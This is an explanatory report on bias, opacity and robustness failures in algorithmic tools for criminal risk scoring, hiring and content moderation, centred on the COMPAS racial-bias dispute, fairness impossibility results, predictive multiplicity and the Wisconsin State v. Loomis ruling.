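# AI in Criminal Sentencing, Hiring and Content Moderation: Bias, Opacity and Robustness Failures

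## What these systems do and how they can go wrong

Courts, employers and social media companies use software to help decide how a convicted person serves a sentence, which applicants get an interview, and which posts and accounts stay online. The software takes in facts about a person or a post and returns a score. If the score passes a set value, called the threshold, some action follows. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms.

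Critics say that these systems treat some groups worse than others (bias), that the people affected cannot learn why a decision was made (opacity), and that the output changes when nothing relevant has changed (poor robustness). These are near-term harms, meaning harms from AI systems already in use. Long-term risk means possible catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, from AI more capable than today's.

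### From inputs to a decision

In sentencing, a risk score estimates how likely a person is to be arrested or convicted again within a set period. One widely used American tool is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe first developed in 1998. The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists five inputs to the tool's violence score: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, past failures to comply with supervision, and problems with work or schooling. The software multiplies each input by a weight, which reflects how strongly that input was associated with new violent offences in Northpointe's data, and adds the results. It then ranks the total against a comparison group of other offenders and reports a decile from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Age has a large effect on the score. In the guide's example, a 51-year-old man with five earlier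 arrests for violence or weapons, the first at 33, is in decile 3. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would be in decile 8. Staff can override the score, and Northpointe expects them to disagree with it in about 10% of cases.

Bommasani and colleagues studied a hiring tool from a vendor called pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in that role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Applicants who score above 0.5 get a "recommend", and those who score below it get a "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications fell below 0.5. The employer makes the final choice, but each position drew 2,404 applications on average, so a hiring manager was unlikely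 to look further at applicants who weren't recommended. Other tools work more like a search engine. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes how Barcelona's public employment agency uses one. An analyst turns an employer's wishes into filters and keywords, a commercial platform returns matching profiles in ranked order, and the analyst picks a shortlist.

A moderation classifier predicts whether a post belongs to a forbidden category such as hate speech. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes the prediction and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a human reviewer. Reviewers decide the cases where the model has low confidence, and Meta trains the next version on their decisions. Meta employs thousands of reviewers, according to *How review teams work* (2024). It has since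 begun to give more of the work to newer AI systems, but it reserves some decisions for people, including the final ruling when a user appeals the disabling of an account, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

Data alone cannot settle where to set a threshold, because the choice depends on which mistakes people will accept. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) advises each agency to find its own "comfort levels" and notes that rural justice systems generally tolerate less risk than urban ones. Agencies also choose the comparison group. In a draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, Wisconsin's corrections department considered which group to use for future scores. The choice can change a person's label, because a decile only ranks that person against the group. Someone in a low decile of a very violent group may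 still be dangerous.

In Pennsylvania, a public commission sets the cutoffs for the risk scores used in sentencing. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.1*, fewer than 5 points counts as low risk (about 18% of offenders) and 12 or more as high risk (about 4%). The sentencing form for offenders in either group is marked "Additional Information Recommended", according to *Section 305.5*, and the judge may ignore the recommendation. Meta sets its own threshold for removing content. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as quoted in Tech Policy Press's *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

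### Counting the errors

Suppose a tool scores 100 defendants and labels half of them high risk. Some years later the court records show who was convicted again.

| | Convicted again | Not convicted again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not labelled high risk | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group who have the predicted outcome, here 40%. The false positive rate is the share of people without that outcome who were flagged, here 20 of the 60 who stayed out of trouble, or one third. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who were not flagged, here 10 of 40, or one quarter. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flags that were correct, here 30 of 50, or 60%.

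The false positive rate and precision both depend on the same 20 wrongly flagged people, but they divide by different totals. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, which implies a precision of 80 to 90%. That figure doesn't measure how many forbidden posts stayed up or what share of innocent posts came down.

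Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the tool in the table flagged only 30 people, 24 of them correctly, precision would rise to 80% and the false positive rate would fall to 10%, but the false negative rate would rise to 40%. Meta halved its mistaken removals in the United States by the end of March 2025, partly by raising thresholds. Unless the classifiers improve at the same time, raising thresholds lets more forbidden content through.

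A score is calibrated across groups when people with the same score have the same observed rate of the outcome in each group. For example, if half the men with a score of 7 reoffend, so do half the women with a 7. Calibration holds only for groups, and Northpointe's guide says its scales identify groups of high-risk offenders, "not a particular high-risk individual". When base rates differ between groups, a score generally cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates across them. This conflict is central to the dispute over COMPAS and race.

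Under US law, a practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended that result. As a first check, regulators compare the groups' selection rates, and a rate below four fifths of the highest group's prompts scrutiny. The result can depend on whether jobs are pooled or checked separately. Across all pymetrics applications, Bommasani and colleagues found that the models recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants, which easily passes the check. When they checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Whether a model that fails the check is also unlawful depends on its justification, and therefore on whether the games predict good work, which the study did not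 test.

### How groups come to fare differently

A model learns to predict a label, the outcome recorded in its training data, and that label may be biased. Nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes, so developers use arrests or convictions. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct, and a model trained on arrests will rate them as riskier. Measuring the model's errors against the same arrest records will not expose the problem, because the model is accurate by that measure. Pennsylvania's commission counted prior convictions instead of arrests to reduce the effect on racial groups. That helps, but its definition of reoffending still requires a new arrest, so it leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. In hiring, the label is often a past hiring decision. Pymetrics modelled success on an employer's existing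 staff, so if the employer had rarely hired older workers, the model could learn that pattern.

Deleting race or sex from the inputs does not prevent bias if a proxy remains. A proxy is a measurable feature or outcome that stands in for something else, as arrest does for crime or a name does for race. Pennsylvania dropped county from its instrument along with race, because many commentators at its public hearings saw county as a proxy for race. The COMPAS questionnaire includes questions about gangs in the respondent's neighbourhood and how many of the respondent's friends have been arrested, and in a segregated city the answers will tend to correlate with race. Proxies can also be hard to spot. The pymetrics games contain no names, schools or addresses, and the company tried to remove bias from every model, yet the disparities still appeared.

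Tools can also go wrong when they have too little data about a group. Men made up 80% of Pennsylvania's sample, and the commission found that removing gender as an input did not change the accuracy of predictions about men. But predictions about women became less accurate, and the tool wrongly classified more women as high-risk, because the single formula mostly reflected the pattern among men. Ignoring group membership therefore does not always make a tool fairer.

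Small numbers also make bias hard to measure. Galdón-Clavell found that the Barcelona agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the rate for men, but the estimate rests on 285 records out of about 497,000, and 24% of all records gave no gender. When a 2008 study by Fass and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of COMPAS varied widely by ethnicity, Northpointe defended the tool by saying that only one white person in the sample had reoffended. The objection is sound, but it shows only that the study could not establish whether accuracy varied by ethnicity.

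### Why a decision can be hard to examine

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity, one of which is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The vendor of the Barcelona platform did not give the agency or the auditor its matching rules, the weights it puts on different signals, or any results of its own fairness tests. Northpointe's guide prints the formula for the violence score but replaces every weight with the letter *w*, so a defendant can see which factors count but not how much each one counts. Pennsylvania chose to be more open, and its commission's *Risk Assessment* page lists studies going back to 2010, including one on the effect of removing age, gender and county.

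Burrell's next kind of opacity arises because the public cannot read code. Publishing a model helps a defendant little if neither the defendant nor the defence lawyer can follow the statistics, though an expert witness could explain them. The last kind comes from the complexity of the learned model and affects even experts. A COMPAS violence score is a sum of five terms, so anyone with the weights could check it by hand. When a model combines thousands of features in ways no programmer chose, even the people who built it cannot list the reasons for its output in this way.

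Burrell's scheme concerns algorithms and omits the simpler case of an institution that gives no reasons. In Barcelona the analysts chose keywords and drew up shortlists without recording why, and the agency kept no record of who was missing from the search results, so a rejected candidate could not learn what happened even from the platform's entire source code.

### When the answer changes and should not

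A system is robust if its output stays accurate and stable when conditions change, when inputs vary in irrelevant ways, or when people try to game it. Conditions change as time passes. Pennsylvania's commission built its instrument on 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, according to *Section 305.2*, and *Section 305.3* has required courts to use it since July 2020. A defendant scored that summer was therefore assessed using patterns at least thirteen years old. Fairness can also change over time. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit in either year would have misdescribed the other. Employers who screen with a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to instructions, can cause such a change themselves by switching models or rewording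 the instructions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of such tools, therefore treats approval as valid only for one particular set-up and proposes also using audits to help decide which changes call for a new assessment.

Irrelevant changes to the input are a daily problem in moderation. Meta gives the example of an image with a false claim about public health. A screenshot of that image adds the computer's menu bar along the top, but the classifier should treat the two alike. A third image looks nearly the same, but two changed words make its headline true, so it should stay up, even though this visual change is much smaller than the menu bar. Meta concedes that these distinctions are fairly easy for people and hard for its technology.

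Gaming means changing the input on purpose to get a better result. Drug sellers on social media use coded language, and once a classifier catches one code word, they can switch to another. Job applicants can copy a vacancy's wording into their profiles. COMPAS relies partly on defendants' own answers, and its questionnaire includes a "Lie Scale" and a test for random responding.

### When equally good models disagree

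A system can pass every test so far and still decide some cases arbitrarily. This can happen when several equally accurate models disagree about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates it with 100 data points and four simple models. Each model gets 75 points right, any two of them disagree on 50, and all four never agree on any point. The developer can't choose among them based on accuracy, but the choice determines how every case is decided.

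Marx and colleagues propose two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model, and discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction would change if a single competitor replaced the chosen model. They tested simple linear models on data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected about COMPAS defendants. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one contradicted it on more than 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. They built these models themselves, so the figures describe the prediction problem, not Northpointe's commercial score. They also proved that the share of people on whom two models disagree cannot exceed the sum of the models' error rates, because two models can give different answers to a yes-or-no question only if one of them is wrong. Predictions of reoffending have high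 error rates, so this limit still allows a lot of disagreement.

A prediction can be correct and still arbitrary in this sense. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) traces some patients' results to the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training a model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reviews earlier research, which found that models disagree most near the decision threshold and about members of minority groups. One remedy in that literature takes two models, finds the region where they differ most and moves their predictions closer together. This makes the predictions more consistent but does not give the person affected a better reason for the result.

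When employers use the same screening vendor, an applicant rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the others than if each employer decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models from the vendor pymetrics that each screened applicants for more than one company, so a rejection at one firm guaranteed a rejection at any other using the same model. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a "do not recommend" for all ten, more than chance would produce. In the study's simulation, applicants had to send 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

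## COMPAS and the dispute over racial bias in risk scores

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) became a prominent example of alleged algorithmic bias in May 2016, when ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that the scores predicted equally well for both groups. The data supported both claims, and researchers then proved that such a conflict is almost unavoidable when the groups reoffend at different rates.

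### What goes into a score

According to ProPublica, Northpointe derives its scores from 137 questions, which are either answered by defendants or filled in from criminal records. The company told ProPublica that its formula for predicting future crime includes education and employment, but it kept the calculations secret. Such risk tools do not use race as an input, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions. They do use age, which correlates with race because Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white defendants.

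The answers feed several scores, including one for any new offence, one for violence and one for failure to appear in court. Each is a decile rank from 1 to 10, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. The general score is meant to predict any new misdemeanor or felony within two years, so new shoplifting counts as much as a new armed robbery.

### ProPublica's study of Broward County

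ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. The study therefore concerns pretrial detention rather than sentencing. Judges elsewhere have consulted COMPAS at sentencing, which led to the Wisconsin case State v. Loomis.

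The reporters matched names and birth dates to court and jail records, and found errors in 3.75% of the 400 random cases they checked. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated scores of 5 or more as predictions of reoffending because Northpointe's guide says that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. The error rates below come from the Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people whose records they could use. The base rates are calculated from the published counts.

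| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants had a medium or high score. Nearly half of the white defendants who did have a new arrest had a low score, a larger share than among Black defendants. When only scores of 8 to 10 counted as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew. The violence score had a similar gap in false positive rates, 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and only about one in five of the people it flagged had a new arrest for a violent crime.

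ProPublica also compared defendants of the same sex with similar ages, criminal histories and later arrests, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. This result is weaker evidence than the error rates because the comparison sorted ages into only three bands. If Black defendants were younger within each band, some of the effect of age would look like an effect of race. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which tries to infer parts of the secret formula from public data, disputes ProPublica's account of what the formula contains. Its reconstruction suggests that the score does not change linearly with age, and that once the effect of age is properly removed, the score does not necessarily depend on race. The paper also suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated.

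*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also found an error in the data. The reporters dropped people without a new arrest if they had less than two years of records, but did not apply the same cutoff to people with a new arrest. This put too many reoffenders in the sample, which inflated the base rates and precision. The error doesn't explain the gap in false positive rates, because that calculation uses only people without a new arrest.

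### The case for the score

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias and argued that the right test is whether precision, the share of flagged defendants who have a new arrest, is equal across groups. In ProPublica's figures, precision was roughly equal, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The small difference even counts against the charge of bias, since flagged Black defendants were slightly more likely to have a new arrest.

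In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp tested calibration on 5,278 of the same defendants. Among people with low scores, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The rates were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores. Adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.69 for white and 0.70 for Black defendants. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

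The violence scores were less well calibrated between races. Among people with high violence scores, 38% of white and 47% of Black defendants had a new violent arrest, although the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for age and sex. The tool was clearly miscalibrated between men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men with a high general score reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

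Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe built the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of how Broward County used the tool, but ProPublica measured the tool as the county used it. They also said that the reporters should not have reduced three risk levels to two without testing the other possible split. When Flores and colleagues tested that split, counting only high scores as a flag, the disparity remained, with false positive rates of 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

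### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV the precision, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. Precision fixes how many wrong flags accompany each correct one, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the rate:

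FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same precision and the same false negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for them have to differ. For example, a tool with 60% precision and a 40% false negative rate in both groups would have a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
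|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups. To reduce group A's false positive rate to 17%, the developer would have to raise the tool's precision in that group or let it miss more reoffenders. If the tool still caught 300 of the group's 500 reoffenders, its precision would have to rise from 60% to 78%, which requires better predictions. If precision stayed at 60%, the tool could catch only about 129 reoffenders, and the false negative rate would rise from 40% to 74%.

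The identity also shows how much of the Broward gap comes from base rates alone. Keeping the precision and false negative rate for white defendants but substituting the Black base rate raises the false positive rate from 23% to 38%. The rest of the increase, to 45%, comes from the other two terms. COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which raised the rate, and its slightly higher precision for Black defendants partly offset this. When one group has higher scores, a single threshold tends to flag a larger share of its reoffenders and also a larger share of its members who do not reoffend.

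Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016 that covers scores on a continuous scale and needs no threshold. It concerns three conditions. The first is that the score is calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 60% of people in either group with a score of 0.6 reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend do too. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

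A few lines of algebra show why. In a group with base rate *p*, let *y* be the average score of reoffenders and *x* the average score of everyone else. The group's overall average is then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, and calibration requires this to equal *p*. Rearranging gives *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same for both groups, so the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. They also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are close to equal or the predictions are close to perfect.

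### Arrests and crimes

Every figure so far counts arrests, which weakens any conclusion about crime. Suppose 48% of the people with a certain score have a new arrest in each of two groups. If police arrest 80% of reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second, the true reoffending rates are 60% and 80%. The score looks calibrated, but it rates people in the two groups as equally risky when those in the first are less likely to reoffend.

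In Broward, the rearrest rate for Black defendants was about 1.3 times the rate for white defendants. If Black reoffenders were 30% more likely than white reoffenders to be arrested within two years, and police arrested nobody wrongly, the two groups would have reoffended at the same rate. The unequal base rates that the theorems depend on would then disappear for crime, though not for arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, gather evidence that differences of this size occur. In one comparison, Black people made up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. Black and white people use marijuana illegally at similar rates, but police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often. The drug figures are persuasive because surveys measure drug use without relying on the police, but they do not show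 how large the difference in the likelihood of arrest is across all the offences COMPAS predicts.

Flores and colleagues concluded that the gap in average scores reflects "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism", but arrest data cannot establish that. ProPublica's error rates have the same weakness, because some people it counted as false positives may have committed crimes without being caught. If police overlook white offenders more often, the white false positive rate includes more of these cases, and the true racial gap could be wider than ProPublica reported.

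### Which measure should count

Precision and calibration matter most to a judge, who sees a score and wants to know what it implies about the defendant. If a 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, a judge who read it the same way for everyone would treat one group too harshly. But a calibrated score can still be unfair. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffended, a tool that gave every member of each group that group's average would be calibrated, although it would judge people purely by their group.

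The false positive rate matters most to defendants who will not reoffend, because it is their chance of being wrongly flagged as high risk. Its weakness is that it depends on who else is arrested. Suppose police began arresting another 500 members of group A on trivial charges, none of whom would reoffend, and the tool correctly rated them all as low risk. The same 200 people would still be wrongly flagged, but the group's false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20% because they would now be 200 out of 1,000 non-reoffenders instead of 200 out of 500.

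A better way to choose a fairness measure is to consider what happens to people with high scores. In Broward, a high score could help keep someone in jail who had not been convicted of the charge. The false positive rate therefore measures a serious harm, and the racial gap in it was a legitimate complaint even though the score was roughly calibrated. If a high score led instead to drug treatment or help with housing, people wrongly scored as low risk would lose out. White defendants, with a false negative rate of 48%, would then have more reason to object.

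### Does fairness cost public safety?

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes that, except in trivial cases, no tool can be both fair and as accurate as possible. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues concluded the same year that, in practice, meeting common definitions of fairness means giving up some public safety, because courts would release more people who go on to commit crimes.

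Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute this. They trained their own models on ProPublica's data and adjusted them until Black defendants and everyone else received low-risk ratings at nearly equal rates. Accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and by 5% for others. They argue that this loss is misleading because it is measured against arrests, while courts care about crime, especially violent crime. A model that predicts arrests less well might predict crimes just as well or better.

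The article reports error counts but is inconsistent about whether "positive" means high or low risk. Its conclusions make sense only if it means low risk. In that case, adjusting the model reduced the number of Black defendants wrongly rated high risk from 63 to 2, but increased the number rated low risk who later reoffended, according to the records, from 107 to 250. Among all other defendants, the first number fell from 27 to 1 and the second rose from 124 to 171. With so few wrong high-risk ratings left in either group, the adjusted model probably rated hardly anyone as high risk.

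Unequal policing explains only part of the increase in missed reoffenders. It keeps many white offenders out of the data, but the additional 143 Black defendants still reoffended unless police arrested them wrongly. The point about violence is stronger, because releasing the 143 would do the public little harm if most of their new arrests were for minor offences such as drug possession. The article does not report how many of the arrests were for violent crimes. It shows that arrest data can exaggerate the harm fairness does to public safety, but not that there is no harm.

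Its other main finding is that AI amplifies bias. In ProPublica's data, Black defendants were 48% as likely as other defendants to receive a COMPAS score of 5 or lower. A standard model trained on the same data reduced that to 38%. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the data the COMPAS training set, but ProPublica's file contains scores the finished tool had already produced. The test therefore shows what can happen when a new model learns from COMPAS scores, but it is weak evidence of how Northpointe's own model treated its original data.

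### Accuracy compared with people and a simpler formula

The fairness debate rests on the assumption that the scores predict well enough to be worth using. In ProPublica's sample, COMPAS predictions were correct about 65% of the time, while predicting that no defendant would reoffend would have been correct 55% of the time. Other tools are not much better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS, which found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73.

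In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people recruited online who had no expertise in criminal justice. Using short descriptions of Broward defendants, these people predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. A simple formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions was also about as accurate. This suggests that most of COMPAS's 137 questions add little to the prediction. A court that used the formula could show a defendant exactly how the formula produced the result.

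The comparison with lay people has held up less well. Participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, so they could adjust, but judges rarely get such feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) tested people without feedback, accuracy was considerably worse. Participants in these experiments also saw only a few relevant facts in a consistent format, whereas a judge has to find them among police reports, victim statements and courtroom impressions. The title of a rejoinder in the journal *Federal Probation* draws a further distinction, describing the algorithm as more accurate than humans and "as Good as a Group of 20 Lay Experts". Pooling many guesses cancels out some individual mistakes, but a defendant usually faces a single judge.

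Studies comparing algorithms with real judges have produced mixed results. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct before trial almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In their simulations, a machine-learning model could reduce such misconduct by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, and found that its recommendations had more errors and more false positives than judges' own decisions. Good results for one algorithm, such as Kleinberg's experimental model, are therefore not a reason to trust another, such as COMPAS.

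### Equally accurate models that disagree

Marx and colleagues' experiments on the COMPAS data raised the possibility that a defendant's rating depends on an arbitrary choice between models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) looks for the same problem in RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi rates prisoners as low, medium or high risk from 43 features, and its ratings inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. Its outcome measure is a return to prison under a new sentence within five years of release, which excludes arrests that never lead to a conviction.

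Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal definition of reoffending into a labelling program, which they applied to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They then trained simple scoring models and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison. RisCanvi, the existing tool, was right 71.5% of the time, while predicting that nobody would return would have been right about 71% of the time. RisCanvi missed 84% of the people who returned.

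The search produced 78 models whose training error was within one percentage point of the lowest found. The models gave very different weights to the same features. Even so, any two models agreed on 91% of people on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. As in earlier research, most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. The best of the models also had similar error rates across age, sex and nationality groups, with a largest gap of about five percentage points. This suggests that developers can sometimes make error rates more equal across groups with little loss of accuracy.

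Singh and Castillo conclude that predictive multiplicity was limited, but the 91% figure isn't comparable to the 44% of COMPAS defendants whose predictions depended on the choice of model in Marx and colleagues' work. The closest equivalent to the 44% is the roughly 30% of Catalan prisoners about whom at least one of the 78 models disagreed with the others, so that their predicted outcome depended on which acceptable model the developers chose. The 78 models are only a sample of the equally good ones, and adding more could raise that share but not lower it.

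They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with a typical single model, this reduced the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. In a group the size of the 2019 test set, about 200 fewer people would be wrongly rated as likely to return to prison, and the tool would miss nearly 80 more who did return. Overall accuracy rose from 65% to 71%, partly because of a gap in the training data. For releases between 2015 and 2018, the data included only people who had returned to prison, because the others had not yet been out for five years when the test group was released. The models therefore learned from a sample with too many reoffenders, and choosing the lowest score helped to correct for this. Singh and Castillo reply that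 any tool trained on recent releases will have the same gap in its data.

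## State v. Loomis and the right to examine a risk score

Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a COMPAS score without either of them knowing how the software calculated it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and set conditions for using such scores. The central issue in the case was how much a defendant needs to know about a score to dispute it.

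### From the plea to the sentence

In early 2013 someone fired shots from a stolen car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed Loomis was the driver and charged him with five offences. He said he had driven the car only after the shooting, and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", so the judge could still consider them. The two offences carried a combined maximum sentence of seventeen and a half years, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016).

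Before sentencing, the state corrections department prepared a report on Loomis and attached his COMPAS scores. He rated high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The report cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The prosecutor cited them anyway as factors in choosing the sentence.

Judge Scott Horne sentenced Loomis on August 12, 2013. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) reprints part of the transcript, and most of that excerpt concerns matters other than COMPAS. Loomis had left prison about two months before the shooting and had repeatedly broken the terms of earlier releases. Horne also thought Loomis was playing down his part in a crime that could have killed bystanders. Near the end, Horne told him that COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the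 community". Horne ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools" suggested that he was extremely likely to reoffend.

Horne imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision. The corrections department had recommended one and a half years in prison on one count and two to three on the other, before any increase for repeat offending. The defence had asked for one and a half years.

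Loomis requested a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, the psychologist David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne denied the request and said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score. An appeals court then referred the question to the state's supreme court.

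### Three arguments and the court's answers

Loomis argued that the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he said he could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how the software weighed each factor. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that a judge had based partly on a confidential report. The Wisconsin court replied that Loomis and his judge had seen the same report. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, including his 12 earlier arrests. The court said he could have corrected any mistakes in those answers and could also have argued that other facts showed the score was wrong.

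Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The court accepted part of this. It noted that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision can get a medium or high violence score without ever having committed a violent offence. The court said that a sentence that depended on such a score would raise due process problems, but that the score gave the judge more information when it was one factor among several. It expected judges to disregard the score when it did not fit the defendant.

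His remaining objection was that COMPAS took his gender into account. The two sides could not agree on how it did so because the formula was secret. Loomis believed that the tool treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only ranked men against other men, which could have lowered his score. The court approved the tool's use of gender without determining how the tool used it. It held that using gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender.

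### The limits and the warnings

Under the ruling, judges may use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also cannot be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe, and judges must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

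- the tool's proprietary status has kept its weights and calculations secret
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies question whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk
- the scores compare defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated them for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change
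- the developer intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

No justice dissented, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had nevertheless refused, without explanation, to let Northpointe file a brief about the tool. Abrahamson would have required sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

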